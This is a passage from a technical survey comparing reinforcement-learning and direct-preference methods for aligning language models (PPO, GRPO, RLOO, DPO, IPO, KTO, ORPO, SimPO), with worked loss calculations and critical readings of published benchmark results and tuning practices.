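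GRPO drops PPO's value model. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses their average score as the baseline. In its usual form, GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, gives every token in an answer the same advantage, and keeps PPO's clipping. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) is simpler. It compares each answer's score with the average score of the other answers in the group, and it doesn't clip or divide by the standard deviation.

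The table shows how much weight three of these methods would give each of four answers to one prompt during training. The scores are invented, and the running average for REINFORCE is assumed to be 0.5. PPO isn't included because it has no single weight per answer.

| Score | REINFORCE | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.5 | +1.33 | +1.41 |
| 1 | +0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −0.5 | −1.33 | −1.41 |

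REINFORCE raises the probability of the two middle-scoring answers because this prompt's answers score better than average, while the group methods leave it unchanged. Since GRPO divides by the standard deviation, its weights would be exactly the same if the scores were 1.01, 1, 1 and 0.99. A prompt whose answers get nearly equal scores from the reward model therefore counts as much as one with a clearly best answer.

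When RLOO samples two answers per prompt, it raises the probability of the better one and lowers that of the worse one with equal weight. DPO does the same with a preference pair. RLOO bases the weight on the gap between the two reward scores, while DPO bases it on the model's implied probability of ranking the pair wrongly. DPO is therefore very similar to reinforcement learning when it trains on pairs that the current model has just written.

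### The case for DPO in 2023

DPO's clearest win came in the experiment on film reviews. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward, the sentiment classifier itself. That second comparison is better evidence about PPO's set-up than about the principle behind it. PPO was optimising the same reward used to compare the methods, and DPO's results show that better models existed. PPO didn't find them, although the researchers had modified a standard implementation and tuned it further.

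On TL;DR, DPO had a 61% win rate against the posters' summaries, higher than PPO's 57% and the best result from best-of-N. Its win rate also fell much less than PPO's at higher sampling temperatures. To check GPT-4's judgements, the researchers asked volunteers to compare three sets of summaries with PPO's best ones, which were generated at temperature 0. They tried two prompts for GPT-4 and included a question in the second about which summary was more concise.

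| Compared with PPO at temperature 0 | Responses from people | Win rate, people | Win rate, GPT-4 (simple) | Win rate, GPT-4 (concise) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, temperature 0.25 | 272 | 58% | 47% | 54% |
| SFT, temperature 0.25 | 122 | 43% | 27% | 32% |
| PPO, temperature 1 | 199 | 17% | 13% | 12% |

With the concise prompt, GPT-4 agreed with people on 67% of the comparisons between DPO and PPO, 79% of those involving SFT and 85% of those between the two PPO temperatures. People agreed with each other on 65% of the DPO comparisons and 87% of the PPO temperature comparisons. Both GPT-4 and the volunteers were therefore least reliable on the DPO comparison, which matters most here. If the 272 responses were independent, DPO's 58% would have a margin of error of about 6 points, which would still leave it ahead. The true margin is wider because some responses judged the same pair.

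In the middle row, people preferred the SFT model's summaries to PPO's best ones 43% of the time. The margin of error with 122 responses is about 9 points, so it isn't certain that they preferred PPO's summaries at all. DPO had beaten a model that human readers found little better than the SFT model both started from, though GPT-4 judged PPO's improvement over SFT to be much larger. In the bottom row, PPO's summaries at temperature 1 lost 83% of the time to the same model's summaries at temperature 0, so temperature had a far bigger effect than the choice between PPO and DPO.

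DPO's lead on news articles also held at temperature 0.25, where it won 31% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 23%. PPO's extra unlabelled Reddit prompts evidently didn't help it here. Results from later studies of transfer to new kinds of input are less clear-cut.

The HH experiment used only dialogues with a single exchange. No SFT model was available, so Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on the chosen replies and then trained it with DPO. As judged by GPT-4, DPO was the only method that improved on the chosen replies without requiring a lot of computation at inference, and it did about as well as best-of-128. The borrowed PPO model never beat the base Pythia-2.8B, though it apparently had 6 billion parameters. A working PPO model of twice the size should do so easily, so this one was most likely broken or badly suited to the test. Best-of-128 is a stronger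 baseline, but using it as a proxy for PPO assumes how well PPO would perform, which the experiment was supposed to find out.

### The replies on behalf of PPO

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a weakness in DPO's loss. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0%, and the dataset holds a single pair, in which the first answer beat the second. The loss compares only those two answers, so DPO can minimise it by never producing the second, wherever the lost probability goes. A model that gives the first answer 10% of the time and the third, which nobody has judged, 90% of the time minimises the loss. PPO can't reach this solution because its KL penalty is infinite for any model that sometimes gives an answer the reference model would never write.

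The example is extreme because real language models give every text some probability, but the same mechanism can operate without a zero probability. PPO applies the KL penalty to whatever the model writes, while DPO's loss does not directly constrain answers outside the dataset. In a toy problem with eight prompts and eight answers, Xu and colleagues saw DPO raise the probability of one unseen answer from 0.11 to 0.23.

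They then looked for the same weakness in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, using SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness. The model had been trained to follow instructions on unrelated data, and 41.6% of its answers were safe. PPO raised this to 99.5%, but DPO raised it only to 55.4%. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model on safe answers from SafeRLHF, so that it started closer to the preference data, DPO reached 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both answers were unsafe raised this to 80.8%, and removing those in which both were safe raised it to 95.8% but made the answers less helpful.

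Iterative DPO closed the rest of the safety gap. In each round, the model generates new answers, a reward model labels them, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. After four rounds, 99.9% of answers were safe, but they were still much less helpful than PPO's, scoring −2.96 against +1.69 on the dataset's evaluation model. A model can be safe while giving answers of little use, so the safety rate alone makes iterative DPO look better than it is.

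On HH, also with Llama 2 7B, the results were closer. The table leaves out ties:

| Method | Wins and losses against SFT | Wins and losses against the chosen reply | Score from a separate reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 58% won, 13% lost | 57% won, 22% lost | 0.718 |
| Iterative DPO | 54% won, 13% lost | 55% won, 27% lost | 0.678 |
| DPO | 53% won, 16% lost | 55% won, 24% lost | 0.611 |

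In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4, PPO beat DPO by 42% to 30%, with 28% ties, and beat iterative DPO by 36% to 28%. With that many ties, a 12-point lead is statistically significant only if the test has at least about 190 prompts. Still, every measure in the table favours PPO.

The paper's most striking results come from programming contests. On CodeContest, PPO solved 22.4% of the test problems, the SFT model 15.2%, and iterative DPO 3.2%. DPO solved none because it had begun to write meaningless code. These results are not evidence about reward models learned from preferences, because PPO's reward came from running the programs on test cases. Test cases measure a program's correctness almost perfectly, and no equivalent test exists for a summary or a piece of advice.

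In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods on chat data. They started both from Tülu 2 13B, an open SFT model. DPO trained directly on preference pairs, while PPO trained on prompts from the same dataset, using a reward model trained on the same pairs. They did this with five datasets, each limited to about 61,000 pairs, and tested every model on 11 benchmarks.

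| Preference data | Average score, DPO | Average score, PPO | PPO's lead on truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | −2.0 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | −2.7 |
| HH | 57.8 | 57.9 | −2.0 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | −8.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +2.2 |

PPO beat DPO on all five datasets, but by an average of only 0.7 points, which is just enough to be statistically significant. PPO gained most in coding (2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3). On AlpacaEval 2, it led by an average of 3.4 points. PPO-trained models were also far more likely to write out their reasoning on mathematics problems, which may explain part of the gain in that area.

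PPO scored an average of 2.5 points lower on truthfulness, but most of that gap comes from Nectar, a collection of answers ranked by GPT-4. Without Nectar the average gap is 1.1 points, and on UltraFeedback, the best dataset overall, PPO was more truthful. The five differences range from −8.0 to +2.2, which is too scattered to show that PPO generally makes models less truthful. The AlpacaEval 2 gain is also uncertain, because the LLM judge that scores the answers could be rewarding length or format.

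In the table, switching from HH to UltraFeedback raised DPO's average by 3.2 points, more than four times the average gain from switching to PPO. For someone with a limited budget, better preference pairs are therefore the first priority.

### Fresh answers against a fixed dataset

PPO differs from standard DPO in both its learning rule and the source of its training answers. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) kept the learning rule fixed and varied only the source of the answers. Both of their methods used the loss of IPO, a DPO variant that steers the margin between the two answers in a pair towards a set target. The offline version trained on a fixed dataset. The online version trained on pairs written by the current model and labelled by a preference model, which was itself trained on that fixed dataset.

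The researchers trained a "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters to serve as the ground truth, relabelled all the data with it, and used it as the final judge. The models in training had 770 million parameters. On TL;DR, both halves of HH and a set of Chatbot Arena conversations, the online version generally had a higher win rate than the offline version at the same KL divergence, and its peak win rate was always higher. The gap was widest on TL;DR and HH helpfulness. Both versions eventually over-optimised and got worse with further training. The tuning favoured the offline version, because its results pool a whole sweep of settings while the online results come from a single setting, though earlier work had tuned that setting extensively for summarisation.

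This result is puzzling because the preference model was trained on the same pairs as the offline method, so the online method had no extra information about how the golden model ranked responses. Tang and colleagues tested several explanations.

The online method's advantage doesn't seem to come mainly from seeing a wider range of answers. When the offline method was trained on every pair from an online run, shuffled into a fixed dataset with the same labels, it hardly improved, except on the Chatbot Arena data. Poor answers in the original dataset don't seem to explain the gap either. When both answers in every pair came from the finished online model, which was very good, the offline method barely improved on the SFT model. Making the model larger, up to 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap only slowly. A gap also remained on most tasks with a loss that only imitates the better answer.

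The preference model ranked pairs more accurately than the offline models. It ranked about 70 to 90% of the training pairs correctly, while the offline models, used as classifiers, peaked at around 70%. But the offline models that ranked pairs more accurately didn't write better answers than the other offline models, and the online models wrote the best answers despite ranking the original pairs no better than chance. This fits the earlier observation that DPO can lower the probability of both answers in a pair, since an offline model can learn to tell two given texts apart without learning to write either of them.

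The offline method did better with data close to its starting point, where the SFT model had written at least one answer in each pair. This suggests that a model learns something useful from a pair when the pair contains the kind of text the model would currently write. A fixed dataset can contain such text at the start of training, but only fresh answers can keep matching the model's writing as it changes.

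The experiment has limits. The models were small even for 2024, the researchers tested them on prompts from the training set, and the judge was another model from the same family. The researchers expected the lesson to carry over to PPO, but they did not test it.

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, found that fresh answers matter most when the starting model would rarely write the best answers. In one artificial task, the reward model favoured the shortest possible answers, which the starting model hardly ever produced. PPO learned to produce them faster when it replaced its answers often than when it worked through a large stale batch. In another, the ideal answer had the average length of the dataset. The starting model's answers were already close to that length, and using fresh answers made little difference.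 On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, more frequent sampling gave higher rewards, as in the first task.

This could explain why fixed data sometimes seems good enough. If a dataset's chosen answers are much like what the SFT model already writes, preference training doesn't have to change the model much. The more it has to change the model, the more a fixed dataset should limit the result.

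### Doing without PPO's machinery

If fresh answers are the main advantage, PPO may use more compute than necessary to get them. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues that PPO was designed for a different problem. In classic reinforcement learning, a program starts from random behaviour, its rewards vary widely, and one bad update can ruin it. A fine-tuned language model starts out competent and puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, so its updates are much less noisy.

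One study removed parts of PPO and tested the effect on HH with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. One setting, λ, controls how much PPO relies on the value model's predictions rather than the reward it actually received. Reward during training was highest when PPO used only the actual reward, and it fell steadily as reliance on the predictions increased. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and turning it off made no meaningful difference. A stripped-down policy-gradient method beat full PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate across TL;DR, HH and several base models. RLOO, which doesn't need a value model, beat both PPO and DPO in every combination of dataset and base model.

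Tajwar and colleagues' experiments suggest that clipping helps when each batch is reused for many updates. In the short-answer task, PPO learned about as well with eight updates per batch as with one, whereas a method that imitated the best of several samples did worse with heavy reuse. They credit PPO's clipping, which guards against learning too much from answers generated by an earlier version of the model. Reuse has some value because generating text is slow. Clipping has almost no effect with one or two updates per batch, which the low rate of clipping suggests was roughly the situation in *Back to Basics*.

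*Back to Basics*, by Ahmadian and colleagues, is easier to reconcile with the two papers in favour of PPO than the titles suggest. Xu and colleagues and Ivison and colleagues found that PPO beat DPO trained on a fixed dataset. Ahmadian and colleagues found that a simpler method beat PPO, but that method also trains on answers the model generates during training.

### Google's ranking of 2025

Spangher and colleagues aimed to replace such one-off comparisons with a single large one. They trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models with 18 algorithms on TL;DR and HH, in more than 3,500 runs that took over 30,000 hours on Google's TPU chips. For each task, every algorithm started from the same SFT model and had the same compute budget. The researchers tuned each algorithm over a grid of three learning rates, three KL penalty weights and three values of a setting specific to that algorithm. They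 picked each algorithm's best run using reward and ROUGE, then had a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model compare that run's answers with the SFT model's on 200 prompts. The table shows some of the win rates.

| Algorithm | TL;DR | HH |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| DPO (online) | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| Best-of-N cloning | 68% | 58% |
| REINFORCE | 64% | 67% |
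| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |
| SLiC | 48% | 52% |
| DQN | 35% | 42% |

Best-of-N cloning trains the model to imitate the best of N answers it has written, so that users don't have to wait for it to write N answers. DQN, an algorithm famous for playing Atari games, evidently doesn't suit this work.

The paper names IPO, DPO, REINFORCE, GRPO and best-of-N cloning as consistently the best methods. The table supports that for TL;DR, but on HH, IPO was no better than the SFT model and best-of-N cloning was slightly behind PPO. Only GRPO, DPO and the two forms of REINFORCE did well on both benchmarks.

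With 200 prompts, the differences among those four are too small to rank them. DPO leads PPO by 11 points on TL;DR and 10 on HH, slightly more than the 9-point margin of error for separate samples. These leads are more convincing if the judge's verdicts on the two models were positively correlated, as is usual. A single run represented each algorithm, and the margin doesn't account for variation between runs.

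The judge is another reason for caution. Spangher and colleagues put its accuracy at 70%, and errors at that rate ordinarily make real differences look smaller. If the judge is right 70% of the time regardless of which model wrote the better answer, even a model that is better on every prompt has an expected win rate of only 70%. GRPO's win rate was 75%, and the excess could be due to chance. If not, the judge was more accurate on these pairs than on those used to check it, or it was biased towards the trained models. The judge and the reward model used in training were both Gemma models, so they may favour the same kinds of answer.

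Some models also earned high rewards in training while repeating themselves. One "summary" in the appendix repeats the fragment "increa" over and over. Spangher and colleagues warn that this kind of collapse sometimes inflated the rewards they had used to choose the best runs.

Most important for the dispute, their online DPO collected new preferences during training, so it had the fresh answers that Rafailov and colleagues' DPO lacked. Its good result shows that DPO's learning rule works well when new labelled pairs keep arriving, but not that a team can skip the reward model and train on a fixed dataset without losing anything.

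### Do the results conflict?

| Study | Starting model | Answers DPO learned from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues, TL;DR | GPT-J, 6B | Fixed dataset | DPO ahead, 61% to 57% |
| Xu and colleagues, HH | Llama 2, 7B | Fixed dataset | PPO ahead, 42% to 30% |
| Ivison and colleagues, five datasets | Tülu 2, 13B | Fixed dataset | PPO ahead by 0.7 points |
| Spangher and colleagues, TL;DR | Gemma, 2B | Fresh answers | DPO ahead, 69% to 58% |
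| Spangher and colleagues, HH | Gemma, 2B | Fresh answers | DPO ahead, 69% to 59% |

The three studies with a fixed dataset disagree, two to one in favour of PPO. The 2025 study also compares DPO and PPO, but it tests a different question, which is which learning rule works best when every method can have new answers.

Fresh data is the best-supported explanation for PPO's wins. Tang and colleagues isolated its effect by holding the loss constant. Labels from a preference model alone do not explain the effect, because the pairs in their shuffled dataset had those labels too. The offline method lacked answers suited to each stage of training. Xu and colleagues' results on HH fit this explanation. Iterative DPO closed more than 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO on the separate reward model's score, and PPO's lead in direct comparisons fell from 12 points to 8. Some of the gap remained, perhaps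 because iterative DPO refreshes its answers only between rounds.

A better reward model seems to improve PPO less than one would expect. Ivison and colleagues replaced their 13-billion-parameter reward model with one of 70 billion. In best-of-16 sampling, the larger one raised the gain over the SFT model from 5.8 points to 10.3, so it was better at picking good answers. In PPO, it raised the average from 62.2 to only 62.8, and most of that came from grade-school mathematics. A reward model trained on more varied data did much better on RewardBench, with 79.8 against 61.0, but produced a slightly worse PPO model.

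However, even a small effect can matter when methods score this closely. When the same researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3 8B, DPO averaged 64.1, PPO with an 8-billion-parameter reward model 64.9, and PPO with a 70-billion-parameter reward model 65.8. The larger reward model therefore added about as much as the switch from DPO to PPO. It also gave PPO information from a model nearly nine times the size of the one being trained, which DPO on the same pairs lacked. That is a fair advantage for reinforcement learning if the aim is to choose a training recipe, but a flaw in the comparison if the aim is to study the algorithms.

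Tuning is the most likely reason for PPO's two poor results. In the 2023 paper, PPO missed the best models even with the true reward, and people hardly preferred its summaries to the SFT model's. In the 2025 study, the methods had tuning grids of the same size, but the grids were not equally useful. The third setting tuned for PPO was the temperature at which the model wrote its training answers (1, 1.5 or 2), and text sampled at 2 is often close to nonsense. For GRPO, it was the number of answers in a group, and larger groups directly improve its baseline. For DPO, it was called a regularisation weight, and its best value on TL;DR was 0. In the standard loss, the model would learn nothing at β = 0, so this version of DPO must differ from the usual one in more than being online.

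Xu and colleagues found that large batches were important for good PPO results, but the 2025 study didn't include batch size in PPO's grid. For chat this may not have mattered much. In Xu and colleagues' tests on HH, all their improvements together raised PPO's score only from 0.706 to 0.718, and even the unimproved version was well ahead of DPO's 0.611. On programming problems, the same changes took PPO from far worse than its SFT starting point to clearly better. The missing refinements are therefore unlikely to explain a weak PPO result on HH on their own, and the temperature or the small model are other possible causes. REINFORCE had the same temperature grid, did best at 1, and still beat PPO, which favours the simpler algorithm because it was easier to tune well in 27 attempts.

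## Do newer variants of DPO improve on a well-tuned DPO?

IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO are among the best-known DPO variants, and each targets a different weakness of DPO.

### What each variant changes

The DPO loss is −log σ(β(h_w − h_l)), where h_w = log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] is the chosen answer's change in log-probability relative to the reference model, and h_l is the same quantity for the rejected answer.

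IPO replaces it with

(h_w − h_l − 1/(2τ))²

DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin h_w − h_l grows, so training can overfit by widening the margin long after the model has learned which answer is better. IPO sets a target of 1/(2τ) for the margin and penalises deviations in either direction.

KTO gives each answer its own loss:

1 − σ(β · h_w − z) for a good answer, and 1 − σ(z − β · h_l) for a bad one

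where z is β times the model's average KL divergence from the reference model. DPO needs two answers to the same prompt, but KTO can also learn from single answers that users have marked as good or bad. Its design follows work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people feel a loss more sharply than a gain of the same size.

ORPO removes both the reference model and the separate SFT stage. Let a be an answer's average log-probability per token and p = exp(a). The loss is

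−log p_w − λ · log σ( log [p_w / (1 − p_w)] − log [p_l / (1 − p_l)] )

The first term imitates the chosen answer, as SFT does, and the second raises its odds relative to those of the rejected one.

SimPO also drops the reference model:

−log σ( β · a_w − β · a_l − γ )

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) argue in *SimPO* that DPO trains on a different quantity from the one that guides generation. DPO's training reward measures an answer's probability relative to a reference model, while generation favours text with a high average log-probability under the trained model alone. After DPO training, the two quantities rank the answers in the same order in only about half of held-out pairs. SimPO trains on the average log-probability directly, which should also reduce the incentive to write long answers. A margin, γ, sets how far the chosen answer's score should exceed the rejected answer's.

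### One pair under five losses

Suppose the chosen answer has 40 tokens and the rejected one 20. The reference model gives them log-probabilities of −60 and −20. Partway through training, the model gives them −54 and −22, so h_w = 6, h_l = −2 and the margin is 8. The trained model's average log-probabilities per token are −1.35 and −1.10.

| Method | Settings | Calculation | Loss | Next update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
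| DPO | β = 0.1 | −log σ(0.8) | 0.37 | Widens the margin, gently |
| IPO | τ = 0.1 | (8 − 5)² | 9.00 | Narrows the margin |
| KTO | β = 0.1, z = 0.1 | [1 − σ(0.5)] + [1 − σ(0.3)] | 0.80 | Raises the chosen answer, lowers the rejected one |
| ORPO | λ = 0.1 | 1.35 + 0.1 × 0.89 | 1.44 | Mostly imitates the chosen answer |
| SimPO | β = 2, γ = 1 | −log σ(−0.5 − 1) | 1.70 | Widens the gap in averages, strongly |

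The sizes of the losses aren't comparable between rows, but the updates are. DPO makes only a small update on this pair because the chosen answer has become more probable relative to the rejected one since training began. SimPO still makes a sizeable update because the chosen answer remains less probable per token than the rejected one. IPO moves the model back towards the reference because the margin has passed its target of 5.

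The example also shows how length affects DPO. If training added 0.1 to the log-probability of every token in both answers, DPO's margin would rise by 2 only because the chosen answer has 20 more tokens, while SimPO's gap would stay the same.

### SimPO's reported gains

Meng and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B with the base and instruct recipes for UltraFeedback. For the instruct models, they replaced the dataset's answers. The starting model generated five new answers to each prompt, and a small reward model picked the best and the worst.

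| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled: DPO → SimPO | Gain | Arena-Hard: DPO → SimPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral base | 15.1 → 21.5 | 6.4 | 10.4 → 16.6 | 6.2 |
| Mistral instruct | 26.8 → 32.1 | 5.3 | 16.3 → 21.0 | 4.7 |
| Llama 3 base | 18.2 → 22.0 | 3.8 | 15.9 → 23.4 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3 instruct | 40.3 → 44.7 | 4.4 | 32.6 → 33.8 | 1.2 |

The largest gains in the paper's abstract, 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.5 on Arena-Hard, come from different models. The choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the AlpacaEval 2 gains, but it could easily explain the 1.2 points in the last row. Longer answers don't explain the gain on Llama 3 instruct, where the two methods' answers had almost the same average length.

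The other variants did much worse in the same experiments. IPO, KTO and ORPO all had lower length-controlled win rates than DPO, whichever model training started from. Meng and colleagues say they tuned every baseline thoroughly and found that many variants offered no advantage over DPO.

SimPO also beat DPO in a 2026 comparison by Yuan and colleagues, who had no incentive to favour it because they were using it as a baseline for their own method. Its lead was 3.3 to 6.4 points on the length-controlled measure across the same four starting models.

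The absolute scores are harder to reconcile. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, DPO reached 22.6% from Mistral base and 24.3% from Llama 3 base, higher than SimPO's scores in the original paper with the same base models and training datasets. Something other than the loss, perhaps the learning rate, the SFT run or the software that generated the answers, changed DPO's score by six or seven points. A gain of that size over a single DPO baseline could therefore disappear if someone else trained the baseline.

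### How unequal tuning creates a gain

Papers commonly compare the best of many runs of a new method with a baseline at its default settings, as Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) complain in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Human Alignment with \*PO*. This can show a gain where none exists, just as reporting only the best of several seeds can. Suppose two methods are equally good, and each one's scores across plausible settings are normally distributed with a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of 2 points.

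| Settings tried | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% |
| 5 | 22.3% |
| 24 | 23.9% |

A researcher who tries 24 settings for one method and only one setting for the other should expect the first method to lead by 3.9 points from tuning alone. If some settings really are better, the winning model is better too, but because of its tuning and not its loss. If the scores differ only by chance, the lead will disappear on new prompts.

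*RainbowPO* shows how much a baseline can gain from longer training and further tuning. After one pass through the data from Llama 3 instruct, SimPO led DPO by 10.0 points on length-controlled win rate, 48.0% to 38.0%. With three passes and further tuning of both methods, SimPO barely improved, while DPO rose to 43.7%, cutting the lead to 4.8 points. SimPO's lead on raw win rate fell from 3.8 points to 0.6, although DPO's answers were by then about a quarter longer than SimPO's.

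Giving each method the same number of runs is fair only if the range of settings suits its loss and the researchers pick the winner on prompts outside the final test. Giving each method the same computing time is also reasonable. Ahrabian and colleagues found that SimPO took almost half as long to train as DPO because it has no reference model, so equal time would allow SimPO nearly twice as many runs.

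Even careful comparisons can fall short of this standard. Ahrabian and colleagues tried five values of β for DPO but 24 combinations of β and γ for SimPO. Under the assumptions in the table, that difference alone would give SimPO a 1.6-point advantage.

### Sensitivity to settings, length and KL

Someone who can do only a few runs needs to know how a method performs at ordinary settings as well as at its best. Ahrabian and colleagues studied this by training Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium on SafeRLHF and testing it on HH prompts. They compared DPO, SimPO and LN-DPO, a version of DPO that divides each answer's log-ratio by the answer's length. They evaluated the answers with a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model.

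At their best settings, SimPO and DPO performed similarly, with SimPO winning 51.1% of direct comparisons and losing 47.5%. The gap widened when the researchers compared the 75th-percentile model from each method, with SimPO winning 54.3% and losing 44.3%. DPO also produced a fair number of models that scored worse than the SFT model they started from. SimPO's advantage in this experiment was mostly that it was less sensitive to poor tuning. That is valuable in practice, but it isn't evidence that SimPO clearly beats a well-tuned DPO.

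For DPO, lower values of β improved results on average but also made them more variable, and the researchers considered 0.05 the best compromise. For SimPO, they recommend a β of 1.0 or 1.5 and a γ of about 1.2.

Length normalisation shortened the answers. DPO's best model averaged 120 tokens per answer, while LN-DPO's answers were 16% shorter and SimPO's were 23% shorter. Both methods also had a lower KL divergence from the SFT model than DPO did, by 26% for LN-DPO and 21% for SimPO. But this measure adds up differences over all the tokens, so shorter answers automatically lower it. Per token, the reduction was 18% for LN-DPO and only 4% for SimPO, so most of SimPO's reduction came from its shorter answers.

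### Which parts of the variants help

Many variants share ideas, so comparing whole methods can't show which change made the difference. *RainbowPO* split more than ten variants into seven components and added them to DPO one at a time, starting from Llama 3 instruct. The table gives the change in AlpacaEval 2 win rate in points, averaged over raw and length-controlled rates, with GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B as judges.

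| Component | Added to DPO | Added to DPO with length normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Length normalisation | +1.76 | – |
| Mixed reference model | +0.04 | +1.59 |
| Scaling by the uncertainty of each pair | +0.16 | +0.35 |
| Rejection sampling to select the pairs | +0.09 | −0.93 |
| Required margin, as in SimPO | −0.74 | −0.51 |
| Squared loss, as in IPO | −1.21 | – |
| Extra SFT term, as in ORPO | – | −2.26 |

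The paper counts four components as effective, evidently the first four. Only length normalisation is clearly supported on its own. The other three raised the average by less than 0.2 points, while a single raw win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Even length normalisation hardly changed the raw win rate with GPT-4 as judge, though it raised the length-controlled rate by 2.4 points and cut the average answer from 2,169 characters to 1,942.

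The margin's poor result is odd because SimPO depends on a margin. The researchers suggest that in SimPO the margin replaces the missing reference model. Subtracting a constant γ has the same effect as comparing the trained model with an imaginary reference that always favours the chosen answer by the same amount. Their mixed reference combines this imaginary model with the real SFT model.

RainbowPO combines length normalisation, the mixed reference and scaling by uncertainty. It raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 41.9% for DPO to 51.7%, though about one point of the gain came from a change to the learning-rate schedule, which isn't part of the loss. Removing the mixed reference from the full method lowered the win rate by 1.1 points with GPT-4 as judge but raised it by 0.7 with Llama 3 70B, so the component's value is uncertain. The researchers also chose some settings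 using AlpacaEval 2 scores, and tuning on the same test used for the final result most favours methods with many settings to adjust.

### Giving every method the same recipe

ORPO is awkward to compare with DPO because it normally has no separate SFT stage and no β. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) removed the SFT term from ORPO's loss, trained an SFT model first, and multiplied the log-odds by β. They made the same changes to ASFT, a related method. Starting from Llama 3.1 8B, the separate SFT stage raised ORPO's length-controlled win rate from 14.8% to 24.1%, level with DPO's 23.4%, but removed ORPO's main attraction, its single-stage training.

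Tuning β mattered just as much. On TL;DR, ASFT beat the reference summaries 87.2% of the time with the best β, but only 43.8% of the time with β fixed at 1. A comparison that left β at 1 would have greatly understated ASFT's performance.

The researchers then compared eight methods, trying at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. On TL;DR, with a 3-billion-parameter model, seven of the eight had win rates between 90.2% and 92.6% on 500 posts, and DPO had 91.2%. These differences are within the margin of error. Nearly every method scored close to the maximum, so the test may have been too easy to show differences between them.

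The methods differed more clearly on UltraFeedback with larger models. The most important factor was whether a method's loss is pairwise or pointwise. DPO, IPO, ORPO and SimPO are pairwise because their preference terms depend on the gap between the two answers' scores. Pointwise losses push the chosen answer's score up and the rejected one's down separately. Raising both scores by 1 therefore changes a pointwise loss but not a pairwise one. Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that pointwise methods waste some of a model's capacity on such shifts, even for pairs it already ranks correctly, leaving less for the hard pairs.

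| Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard | Win rate |
|---|---|
| SimPO (pairwise) | 21.5% |
| ORPO (pairwise) | 20.9% |
| IPO (pairwise) | 19.1% |
| DPO (pairwise) | 19.0% |
| APO-Zero (pointwise) | 17.3% |
| Cal-DPO (pointwise) | 15.2% |
| NCA (pointwise) | 15.1% |
| ASFT (pointwise) | 13.5% |

If being pairwise made no difference, the four pairwise methods would take the top four places by chance one time in 70 (p = 0.014), since there are 70 possible sets of four among eight methods. The pairwise methods also took the top four places with Mistral 7B, but results for the 3-billion-parameter model were mixed. The researchers think the type of loss matters most when a task is neither very easy nor very hard for the model.

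The evidence supports their point about pairwise losses better than their claim that, after tuning, every method performs similarly to DPO or worse. SimPO and ORPO were about two points ahead of DPO in the table. Each score has a margin of error of about two points, so those leads are inconclusive, but they don't show that the methods are equal. The choice of loss can still matter a good deal on a particular test. With Mistral 7B, IPO had a slightly higher length-controlled win rate than SimPO (24.5% to 23.1%) but a much lower Arena-Hard score (15.9% to 22.3%).

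### Other starting models and other tests

KTO scores each answer separately, so on this account it should do poorly, as it did in Meng and colleagues' experiments. But in *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) concluded that KTO was consistently the best of four methods. They trained Mistral 7B with DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO from three starting points: the pretrained model, an SFT model and an instruct model.

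KTO's lead in their tables is weaker than that. When training started from the instruct model, IPO scored 7.60 on MT-Bench, KTO and DPO both scored 7.51, and KTO averaged 70.6 on seven reasoning tests against DPO's 70.3. KTO led DPO by 4.7 points on grade-school mathematics, but CPO scored slightly higher than KTO. Gorbatovski and colleagues also point out that Saeidi and colleagues kept β fixed.

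DPO and IPO did badly on MT-Bench when trained directly from the pretrained model, while KTO and CPO scored about as well as when they started from an SFT model. A comparison that leaves out SFT can therefore favour KTO for a reason that doesn't apply when models go through SFT first, as they usually do. All four methods also scored best on MT-Bench with only 1,000 to 10,000 preference pairs, so training on all of UltraFeedback may understate how well each can perform.

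For their survey, Liu, Fang and colleagues trained new models by applying DPO and eight alternatives to Meng and colleagues' four starting models. They tested the new models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six benchmarks with known answers. The table gives average scores for the starting models and five of the methods.

| Method | Mistral base | Llama 3 base | Mistral instruct | Llama 3 instruct |
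|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting SFT or instruct model | 25.4 | 31.9 | 34.9 | 38.6 |
| DPO | 26.8 | 33.9 | 34.2 | 38.2 |
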